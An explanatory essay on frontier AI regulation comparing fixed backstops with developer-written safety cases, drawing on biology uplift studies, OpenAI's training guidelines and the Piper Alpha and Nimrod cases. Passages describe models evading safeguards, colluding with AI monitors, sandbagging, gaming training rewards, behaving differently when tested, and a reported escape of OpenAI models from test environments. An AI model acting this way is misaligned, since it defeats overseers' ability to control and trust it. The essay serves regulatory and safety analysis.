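# Fixed backstops and developer-built safety cases in frontier AI regulation

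## The decision regulators face

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and policies that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. Much of it comes down to deciding whether a company can release a new model it has trained. One of the regulator's concerns is that a model that can guide a student through a laboratory protocol might also guide someone who wants to make a pathogen. The company says its model gives no meaningful help of this kind, and that a novice with the model is no closer to a biological weapon than a novice with a search engine.

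A regulator can judge the company's argument that its model is safe, check the evidence behind it, and approve the release if the argument holds up. The regulator can instead apply a requirement that does not depend on the argument. For example, it could require every model of a given class to run behind a filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens, even if the company thinks its own model is harmless.

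A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Models that were at the frontier in mid-2025 are far behind it in December 2026. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and decides how people may use it. A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers risk, such as misuse filters, monitoring, or protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

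A *risk model* is an account of how a system could cause harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe that harm is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes its core as an understanding of the chain of events that leads to harm. For a biological attack, the chain runs from a person's intention through knowledge, materials and laboratory work to the attack itself, and whoever writes the risk model has to identify the links where an AI model makes a difference.

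In a *safety case*, a developer uses evidence to build a structured argument that its system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes the argument. A safety case has to explain why test results, or the good practices a developer followed, add up to acceptable risk, rather than just list them.

A *fixed backstop* is a requirement or limit that applies regardless of the developer's safety case or risk model. The compulsory pathogen filter is one, provided no evidence can exempt a developer from it. A cap on how many people may use a new model in its first months would be another.

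### Rules and principles

Lawyers have long distinguished rules from principles. A rule, such as "encrypt the weights", specifies the behaviour, and an inspector can check whether the developer complied. A principle, such as "keep risk acceptably low", specifies the goal and leaves the developer to decide how to achieve it. Schuett and colleagues illustrate the difference with driving. A driver subject to a limit of 70 miles per hour knows before setting out what the law allows, while a driver told to keep to a reasonable speed has to make a judgement that somebody else assesses afterwards.

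Rules give companies certainty and cost relatively little to enforce. But they become outdated and encourage box-ticking or even cheating. Schuett and colleagues point to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emissions limits in the test and exceeded them on the road. Principles stay relevant for longer, and they suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour would reduce the risk. But they cost more to enforce and leave "acceptable" undefined. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm.

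Most real requirements fall somewhere between the two. Schuett and colleagues placed nine safety practices from a UK government list on a spectrum from specific to abstract. They concluded that duties to report information could already be quite specific, that security for the weights belonged near the middle, and that duties to prevent misuse should stay abstract for now because the best techniques keep changing. The same reasoning applies to the pathogen filter. A legislator who writes one filtering technique into law will probably regret it, but a duty to have some filter that works is less likely to become outdated.

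A fixed backstop must hold even when the developer's evidence is wrong, and not every rule does. A regulator could require developers to encrypt their models' weights but exempt any developer who shows that its model is weaker than one already free to download. That rule is specific, but the right evidence lifts it. A rule to "keep risk acceptably low" may bind every developer without exception, but whether a developer has met it depends on that developer's evidence, so it cannot hold when the evidence is wrong.

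### Why the evidence seldom settles it

A regulator who takes the first route and looks at the research on novices using AI in biology will find two careful studies from February 2026 that leave opposite impressions.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the frontier models of the day from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A developer could honestly cite this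 result in a safety case.

This is weaker support than it looks, because there were only nine completions in all. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or raising them about 2.6 times. People with AI also completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked at higher rates. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4 times, though the interval again included no effect.

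*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with AI outscored the experts.

The models were of roughly the same generation, so the gap comes mostly from what each team measured. Which result matters more depends on what makes a weapon hard to build. If the main obstacle is laboratory skill, the laboratory trial is the better guide and the developer's claim looks fairly good. The computer study is more relevant if the obstacle is knowing what to do, or if an attacker can recruit people who already have the laboratory skills. A regulator still has to judge which is the case after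 reading both papers carefully. Both teams also tested models from 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the much stronger model now awaiting approval.

The developer is better placed to fill the gap. Buhl and colleagues observe that expertise in frontier AI is largely inside the companies, and developers learn about their own models earlier and in ways that are hard to pass on, even when a law obliges them to share. One example is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through prompting, extra tools or further training. A test without it can make a capable model look harmless. The best methods differ from model to model, so a model's developers tend to know best which ones to use, and Schuett and colleagues doubt that government bodies could specify how to do it.

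The company that builds the safety case also profits from approval. If the model contributes to a disaster, most of the cost falls on other people and may exceed what the developer could pay in compensation. Schuett and colleagues therefore expect market pressure to lead developers to spend too little on safety. They are less sure what a regulator should conclude from this. Bad incentives are a reason not to let companies interpret a loose principle for themselves, but also a reason to expect them to look for loopholes in a tight rule, so both approaches need close oversight.

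Close oversight requires access to the models, which governments do not always have. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses that the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, is not a regulator and depends on companies to cooperate. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic might keep their next models from it. Officials without access to a model can still read the developer's argument, but they cannot rerun the tests.

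### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who relies on such evidence can mistakenly allow the release of a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. Schuett and colleagues raise the same two errors when they discuss which models a law should cover. Cautious legislators define the scope broadly and include harmless systems, while permissive ones define it narrowly and miss some that matter.

Holding back a safe model also means losing its benefits. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over the next decade. Any single release accounts for only a small part of that, but a regulator that refused releases by default would lose much of it over time.

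A little arithmetic shows how the two errors trade off. Let *p* be the probability, in the regulator's eyes, that the model is dangerous. Let *L* be the loss if a dangerous model goes out, and *B* the benefit that society forgoes if a safe one stays in. Release carries an expected cost of *pL*, and refusal an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Release is the better choice only when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

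If the loss would be ten times the benefit, the regulator should approve whenever the chance of danger is below about 9%. If it would be a thousand times the benefit, the cut-off drops to about 0.1%, and a trial in which nine people finished the work cannot by itself justify that much confidence. This calculation is crude, because danger comes in degrees and the regulator can usually attach conditions instead of refusing outright, but it separates two inputs that arguments about AI safety tend to blur. The ratio of *L* to *B* is a judgement about what society should tolerate, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. The value of *p* depends on evidence, most of which comes from the developer.

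Under a fixed requirement, the regulator no longer has to estimate *p* for each model, but both errors remain possible. The legislator now risks making them in advance, for a whole class of models, some of which do not exist yet. The requirement may be too low to catch the dangerous models, or so high that it burdens the rest. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench policies that do not work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

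### Who writes, who judges, and what evidence can change

Disputes about self-regulation often run three questions together. Who writes the evidence? Who judges it? And can any evidence, however good, lift the requirement? The answers vary independently. Here are four arrangements that a government might apply to the biological claim:

| Arrangement | Who writes the evidence | Who judges it | Can evidence lift the requirement? |
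|---|---|---|---|
| The company follows its own release policy | Developer | Developer's leadership | Yes |
| The regulator must approve a safety case | Developer | Regulator | Yes |
| Outside laboratories test the model before approval | Outside testers | Regulator | Yes |
| Every covered model must run a pathogen filter | Developer, to show that the filter is in place | Regulator | No |

Much of the public argument is about the first two questions. Critics object that companies test their own models, and reformers propose independent auditors or a stronger regulator. Those are improvements, since an outside laboratory has less reason to prefer a reassuring result. But a government could have outsiders run every test and still have no backstop, because a convincing enough report would get the model released with no safeguards. That is fine if the report is right, but if the whole field misunderstands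 how novices learn laboratory work, independent testers will probably share the mistake.

A regulator can keep a fixed backstop even when the developer writes all the evidence in the safety case. That evidence then affects only what the developer must do beyond the backstop.

Under California's 2025 frontier AI law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, as Singer and colleagues explain, and government bodies have powers to verify the companies' claims. The law leaves open whether there should also be a fixed backstop.

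Developers who write the evidence also tend to choose its form, which makes it harder to judge. In the European Union, they have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risk. As a result, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report by the research group GovAI, methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that officials struggle to compare different companies' findings. A standard format would help, and it would not require anyone to decide whether evidence should be able to lift a requirement.

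### Using both routes at once

Regulators don't have to pick one route for everything. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases for frontier AI, still suggest that regulators add specific rules where they understand a risk well, or mandate particular safeguards. They also propose that regulators first use safety cases at the frontier to learn which practices work, then turn those practices into plain rules for later models of similar capability. Bank regulators already combine the two routes. They let a bank estimate its own risk, but a rule called the output floor limits how far that estimate can reduce the capital the bank must hold.

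For the biological claim, a combined regime might require every developer of a frontier model to protect the weights and run a pathogen filter, with no exemptions. The regulator would then use the developer's safety case to decide whether to allow access to the public or only to vetted laboratories, and how much monitoring the release needs. If the developer is right about its model, the filter is a modest waste that will annoy some legitimate biologists, but it still guards against novices getting the model's help if the developer is wrong.

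How much protection a filter requirement gives depends on the filter. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information out of the models despite their safeguards. If a rule requires a filter without specifying how well it must work, developers could comply fully and still provide little protection.

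## How a safety case works

A developer writes a safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. Reviewers inside or outside the company look for weaknesses in it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, usually the company's leadership or a regulator. The reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so a developer that cannot make a convincing argument has no grounds for going ahead.

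Engineers in aviation, oil and nuclear power have long used safety cases. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues published one of the first detailed papers on how they might be applied to frontier AI, and the idea caught on quickly. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that two major international reports on AI safety took their definitions of a safety case from that paper and an earlier framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues.

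### The parts of a safety case

The *scope* is what the developer is vouching for: a particular version of the model, with particular safeguards, open to particular users for a limited time. It also lists the changes that would require a new safety case. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer leaves a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and tools and for a limited amount of further training. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

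Scope is a problem for frontier AI safety cases because companies release their models to the public for almost any purpose, and nobody can check every way such a model might do harm. A developer that cannot defend a general release may still be able to defend a narrower one, such as a release to a few vetted security firms.

The *objective* is the standard the system has to meet. In the same sketch, the model must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Other industries often use three bands. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, risk below a lower limit needs no further reduction, and the operator must make any risk in between "as low as reasonably practicable". An objective can also be a comparison. For instance, developers of self-driving cars often aim to show that their cars are no more dangerous than human drivers.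 Buhl and colleagues expected early AI safety cases to use something easier to measure than risk, such as whether the model has a certain dangerous capability. Under regulation, the regulator would normally set the objective.

The developer then breaks the objective into *claims* that, if all true, mean the model meets it. An *argument* explains why the smaller claims together imply the larger one, and why the *evidence* is good enough to support each of them. Engineers often draw this as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches. Evidence can be almost anything observable, including test results, expert judgements, forecasts and records of company procedures. Reviewers have to check whether the smaller claims imply the larger one and whether the evidence supports them, and they may rerun some tests.

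Evidence rarely proves a claim outright. Safety engineers use *defeater* to mean a doubt that, if justified, would refute a claim or show that the evidence doesn't support it. A good safety case includes the defeaters its writers could think of and their answers.

### An example

Suppose a developer wants to offer a mid-range model over the internet to anyone with a free account, while keeping the weights within the company. The developer thinks the model is too weak to give serious help with a cyberattack. The example below adapts a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, who stress that it only illustrates the format and might not be adequate for a real system.

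The top claim is that public access to this model for the next year does not create an unacceptable risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. To support it, the developer chooses two red lines, meaning levels of capability at which a model would start to be of serious help. One is finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in widely used software. The other is breaking into a well-defended network without human guidance. The top claim now rests on four sub-claims:

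| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The red lines cover every way this model could give serious help | A study of possible attacks, checked by outside security experts | Attackers could use the model in a way nobody considered, such as deceiving thousands of employees at once |
| A model below the red lines adds almost nothing to an attacker's chances | Expert consultation, and a trial of people attempting attacks with and without the model | Many small kinds of help add up |
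| This model is below both red lines | The developer's test results, and a report by outside testers who tried to make the model do its worst | The testers did not get the most out of the model, or it deliberately did badly |
| It will stay below them for a year | A forecast of gains from better prompting and tools, with a margin for error | Someone finds a technique that improves the model faster than the forecast allowed |

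Suppose the testers gave the model one attempt at each hacking task, without tools, and it nearly always failed. A real attacker would let the model run its code, read the error messages and try again, perhaps hundreds of times. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The testers still need to run the same tasks with tools and repeated attempts.

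Without that test, the developer has no good reason to believe that the model is below the red lines. The top claim needs all four sub-claims, so it is unsupported too, however good the rest of the work is. The model may still be harmless, but the developer has not shown that it is. Because the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, the release should wait until someone runs the test.

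A different gap might not matter. If nobody had tested how easily users could bypass the model's refusals, the argument would be just as strong, because it never relied on the model refusing anything. A list of test results would not show which gaps weaken the argument, and this is one of the better reasons for writing the argument down.

Some doubt remains even when the developer has run every test. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each sub-claim and treats the doubts as independent. The chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Suppose also that the yearly risk is one in ten million if they are all true, and one in ten thousand if any of them is false. The overall risk is then

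0.81 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.19 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁵,

which is about 190 times the limit in the sketch. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. These figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever the limit is very low and the reviewer is only fairly confident. A very strict numerical objective therefore requires a degree of certainty that nobody has about frontier AI, and some researchers want safety cases to include explicit estimates of how likely each claim is to be true.

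### The main types of argument

The argument in the example is an *inability argument*, which claims that the model cannot do serious harm even if it or its users try. Another example is the claim that a model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons. To support an inability argument, a developer needs tests of dangerous capabilities and some justification for where it drew the red lines. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to use inability arguments because companies were already running such tests. They also expected these arguments to stop working as models improved.

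In cybersecurity, the most capable models are at or very close to the point where a developer can hardly argue that its model is too weak to help an attacker. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

The developer can instead make a *control argument*, that safeguards prevent the harm the model could otherwise do. To support it, skilled people have to spend a long time trying to get past the filters, and the developer has to measure how often its monitors catch them and how quickly staff respond. The central test is now whether testers can trick the model out of its refusals, which was irrelevant in the example. Protecting the weights also matters more, because someone who stole them could run the model without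 the filters. If the developer is worried that the model itself might misbehave, testers have to assume that it will try to evade its safeguards. And if the monitor is another AI system, the developer needs some reason to think the two will not collude.

A developer could also argue that the model is able to cause harm and has the opportunity, but reliably won't. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence for this *trustworthiness argument*, because a model might behave badly only in rare situations that no tester thought of, or behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers hope that studying a model's internal workings will eventually provide better evidence.

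In a *deference argument*, the developer relies on other AI systems that have checked the model and judged it safe. The developer then has to justify trusting those systems. It could point to their record on similar problems where people could verify the answers, but it would still have to explain why that record carries over to problems that people cannot check.

Buhl and colleagues took these four types from Clymer's framework. In 2024 they wrote that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, but that the other three types lacked well-established methods. This is a concern because developers need those three for the models with the most dangerous capabilities.

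A developer can also avoid estimating the risk directly by comparing its model with one already in use, or by showing that it followed accepted guidelines, as European railway operators may do. But a comparison is only as reassuring as the older model, and guidelines help only if following them makes a model safe.

### Frameworks, system cards and audits

AI companies already publish a lot about safety, but mostly not as safety cases. A *safety framework* is a company's policy for managing the risks of all its models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they include conditions under which the company would stop development or release, and tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not release a model that reaches the "High"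 threshold for a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them.

A safety case covers one model in one setting. The developer can start from its framework, for instance by arguing that the model is below every threshold in it, but then has to defend the thresholds. If OpenAI put its "High" threshold in the wrong place, a model could comply with the framework and still be dangerous.

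A *system card* is a document that a company publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already contain implicit inability arguments. Readers have to work out for themselves why the evidence should be enough, or which missing result would change the conclusion.

In an *audit*, someone other than the developer checks the developer's work. An auditor might examine whether the company followed its framework, or review a safety case and rerun some of its tests. An audit's usefulness depends on how much access the auditor has. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. He considered the assessors credible, but thought the arrangement fell short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,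 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, all at the University of York, approach the subject from safety assurance, the engineering field that developed safety cases. They think AI researchers have adopted the name but left out much of the practice. The main reason for using safety cases is that dangerous industries already use them, and Clymer's group and Buhl and colleagues both justified the method partly on that basis. If the AI version omits the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' experience is no longer a reason to expect it to work.

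Feakins and colleagues are most concerned about the omission of work done before a system is finished. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system goes out of service, whereas AI researchers have mostly proposed starting with a finished model and looking for problems. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one part of the case for its safety. In the cyber example, the developer would also have to explain whether it kept hacking material out of the training data, whether it trained the model on hacking tasks, and why.

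This is a good criticism of much of the field, but less so of Buhl and colleagues, who recommended that developers begin the case during development and update it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the discussion too brief. Their advice is also harder to follow for AI than for engines, because engineers understand well how an engine's design affects its strength, while nobody can yet reliably predict which training choices will make a language model safe. Feakins and colleagues also expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on frontier models. Still, a record of how the developer trained the model is most useful where tests are least informative, such as when the model can detect that it is being tested.

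Feakins and colleagues also want developers to analyse hazards systematically before arguing that a system is safe. In established practice, engineers list the hazards, remove those they can, and make the rest less likely or less severe. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The training data is too large for developers to remove every trace of this knowledge. They can use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and add further safety training because those refusals are imperfect. Someone then has to take responsibility for the remaining risk and for any side effects, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

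It is less clear who should decide what counts as a hazard. Clymer's framework covers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask when a known fault, such as training that gives a model the wrong goal, would start to count under that definition, and whether it would have to be on course to kill a certain number of people. The question matters to regulators because a developer can write an excellent safety case about the hazards it chose and leave out the others.

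One of their smaller complaints applies to the example above. They found that a published template for a cyber inability argument attaches evidence straight to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument in between. In the example, the model's failure on the developer's tests does not by itself show that it is below the red lines. The developer also has to argue that the tests are at least as easy as the real task and that the testers tried as hard as an attacker would.

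Safety engineers call a safety case that exists only to get approval "paper safety". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also worries that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will bias their thinking, and he would rather they concentrated on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is largely a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. That may be true of good safety cases, but a company that wants to release a product has an obvious reason to write one just to get approval.

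### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training, well before release. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A model can become dangerous during training even if no customer ever uses it, for example by breaking out of its test environment.

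OpenAI does not claim that its documentation yet amounts to a safety case. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says that new and unexpected complexity at each level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The most detailed account of the procedure comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation has to cover three things:

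- **Alignment training.** Staff and automated tools look for flaws in the training tasks that would let a model earn rewards by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** OpenAI secures both the closed environment in which the model works and the computer systems around it, and keeps records that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** The monitors should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds, and staff have a fixed time to respond to high-priority alerts.

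Once the training team has written its case, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent that the team has to answer. The case then goes to a group of senior leaders that includes the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the training run. The leaders in charge of the run are also accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

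The written dissent is a sensible answer to Greenblatt's worry, since it gives at least one person the job of arguing the other side. The veto makes wrongly approving a run less likely, because any one of the three reviewers can stop it over a problem that the other two miss. But all three work for the company that wants the model, and a dissenter has to be able to criticise a colleague's project without suffering for it.

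The procedure depends on staff being able to dissent, and there is some reason to doubt that OpenAI's staff can. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that executives ignored two employees' warnings months before OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI's decision to fire them had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. This is their own account of a dispute with their employer, but Wang had been one of the leaders of the company's safety cases programme.

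If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected training run pauses automatically. This is the part of the guidelines that most resembles a fixed backstop, because the run pauses no matter how persuasive its safety case was. But the monitors have to detect the problem first, and an employee who acknowledges an alert and wrongly dismisses it can apparently keep the run going. OpenAI can also change the rule, because it wrote the rule itself rather than having a regulator impose it.

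Under the guidelines, OpenAI should also start a plan for pausing every run that relied on a safety case if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate that case, such as a new security flaw. Auditors should have enough access to verify the case, and OpenAI should publish its findings after investigating a serious incident. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the company wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading another model's work. Otherwise a fault in one model could spread to the next after the company had fixed the original.

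These measures at least partly address the York engineers' criticism about timing, since they apply while the developer is still shaping the model. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them, so they are better evidence of what the company thinks it should do than of what it does.

### What researchers expect

Researchers disagree about how much safety cases can achieve. An informal survey of the field describes the arguments but can't show how many people hold them, because only Clymer and an anonymous expert replied directly and the other opinions came from published writing.

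The anonymous expert expects safety cases to have a strong positive effect, reasoning that companies want to release systems that may be unsafe and should therefore have to explain why they think the systems are safe enough. Clymer thinks safety cases mainly help researchers' own thinking. Considering them led him to take seriously failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen once millions of people use a model. Greenblatt agrees that safety cases could influence companies but expects the effect to be small, especially on less responsible ones.

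They differ more on whether developers can write convincing safety cases in time. Clymer thinks companies could already provide high assurance against some kinds of misuse, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, if skilled testers can't get past the safeguards and the company watches for criminals selling ways around them. He does not expect high assurance against extinction-level threats from far more capable AI for at least five years, because nobody can safely learn about those threats by trial and error. But if each trusted AI system helps check a more capable successor, he thinks developers could be more than 90% confident that such AI is safe, and perhaps more than 95% confident after a couple of years of careful research. Even 95% confidence leaves a far higher risk than the one in ten million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

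Greenblatt is more pessimistic. He doubts that companies can, within about four years, protect their models from the most capable thieves or deal adequately with models that secretly work against their developers. He also doubts that a company would slow down on its own because it had failed to write a convincing safety case.

For now, both would prefer companies to publish reports on the risks they find. A company can write an honest risk report about a model it cannot show to be safe, and if it is going to release the model anyway, other people can at least learn the dangers.

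## What safety cases have done in other industries

Britain has used safety cases in offshore oil, military aviation and nuclear power long enough to show what they can achieve and how they fail.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms fed gas to the fire, which destroyed Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance.

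Cullen's report came out in November 1990, and the government immediately accepted all 106 recommendations (Barrell, 1992). The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, became responsible for reviewing them. An operator must show that its safety management is adequate and that it has reduced the risk of major accidents as far as is reasonably practicable. Since the end of November 1995, it has been illegal to operate an installation until HSE has accepted its safety case.

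The regulations also define a major accident. The 1992 definition included fires and explosions that kill or seriously injure people, major structural damage, helicopter collisions and failures of divers' life support. An operator therefore has to cover explosions in its safety case even if it considers them unlikely. AI developers have much more freedom to choose which hazards their safety cases cover.

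HSE used its power to object. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995) reports that by March 1995 HSE's assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and another 575 that might have prevented it. Operators responded by installing new equipment, redoing risk assessments and protecting escape routes better against fire. One manager said the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". HSE suspected that the knowledge that an inspector would probe the case did at least as much good as the inspectors' comments.

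### What the accident figures show

HSE also looked at 13 installations whose safety cases estimated the risk before and after planned improvements. The expected number of deaths across all 13 fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a drop of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. These estimates come from the operators' own risk models and assume that the operators would carry out the planned work, so they show that operators found things to fix but not how many lives were saved.

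Offshore deaths are now rare. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) records four in the ten years to 2021. The workforce was about 22,000 in 2021. None of the deaths came from a fire or explosion. One person fell from a height, and another died during routine lifeboat maintenance. The figures exclude deaths on helicopter flights to and from the platforms.

Leaks of oil and gas are a better guide to the risk of another Piper Alpha, because they happen often enough to count. HSE's figures for the first and last years of the decade are:

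| Releases | 2012 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 8 | 1 |
| Significant | 39 | 15 |
| Minor | 58 | 53 |
| Outside the production process, such as diesel spills | 0 | 22 |
| Total | 105 | 91 |
| Total per million barrels of daily production | 67 | 67 |

The total fell, but so did production, and the rate in the last row did not change. That row somewhat understates the industry's improvement, because HSE changed which spills it classified and the 2012 total includes none from outside the production process. Excluding those spills lowers the 2021 rate to about 51, roughly a quarter below 2012. Major releases fell much more, but there were so few that a single bad year makes a large difference.

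Acheampong et al. found a statistically significant fall in releases between 1995 and 2011, after controlling for the age, type and location of installations. Energy Voice reported an average fall of 3.2% a year, or about 40% over 16 years. This is the best evidence in favour of the regime, but it cannot isolate the effect of safety cases because the regulations covered every installation in British waters, leaving no comparison group.

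HSE declined to attribute the fall in estimated risk to the safety case regulations alone, because too much else had changed at the same time. In 1989, before any operator had to write a safety case, the government required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. This fixed rule dealt directly with the way gas from other platforms had fed the fire. Companies also made voluntary engineering changes after the disaster. When researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies for HSE, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management. Most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report.

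The absence of a second Piper Alpha doesn't settle whether safety cases prevent disasters either. Suppose the old rules would have led to one such disaster every 20 years on average, and safety cases made no difference. The chance of having none in the 31 years since the regime took full effect would be e^(−31/20), or about 21%. A regulator would have to wait about 60 years without a disaster before that chance fell to 5%.

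Charles Woolfson, a critic of the regime, argued that the rate of deaths and serious injuries had not improved significantly since Piper Alpha, and that companies were "massaging" their injury statistics to keep regulators away. The later figures look better, but most of them still depend on what operators report.

Safety cases have also grown longer. Thompson and Taylor, both safety consultants, describe documents of 800 to 1,000 pages that are little use to anyone except a regulator or a specialist. They accept that writing a safety case while designing an installation makes the installation safer, but they complain that operators increasingly write to satisfy the regulator, whose regulations had grown in number from 17 to 41 since 1992. The Piper Alpha fire started with a failure to isolate equipment properly, and in December 2025 HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major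 accident hazard risk* still listed the same general kind of mistake among the main causes of offshore leaks.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case completed in 2005 concluded that the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft was safe. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed onto a very hot pipe, in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system.

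The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The safety case was the best chance to catch them, and Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

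The Ministry of Defence gave most of the work on the Nimrod safety case to BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's home base took no part in it, and very few of them knew the safety case existed, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

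BAE Systems listed the fire risk from the hot pipe as Hazard H73 but never properly assessed it. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. The company deliberately did not tell the ministry how much remained unfinished, and gave the impression that the job was complete. The ministry's Nimrod team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

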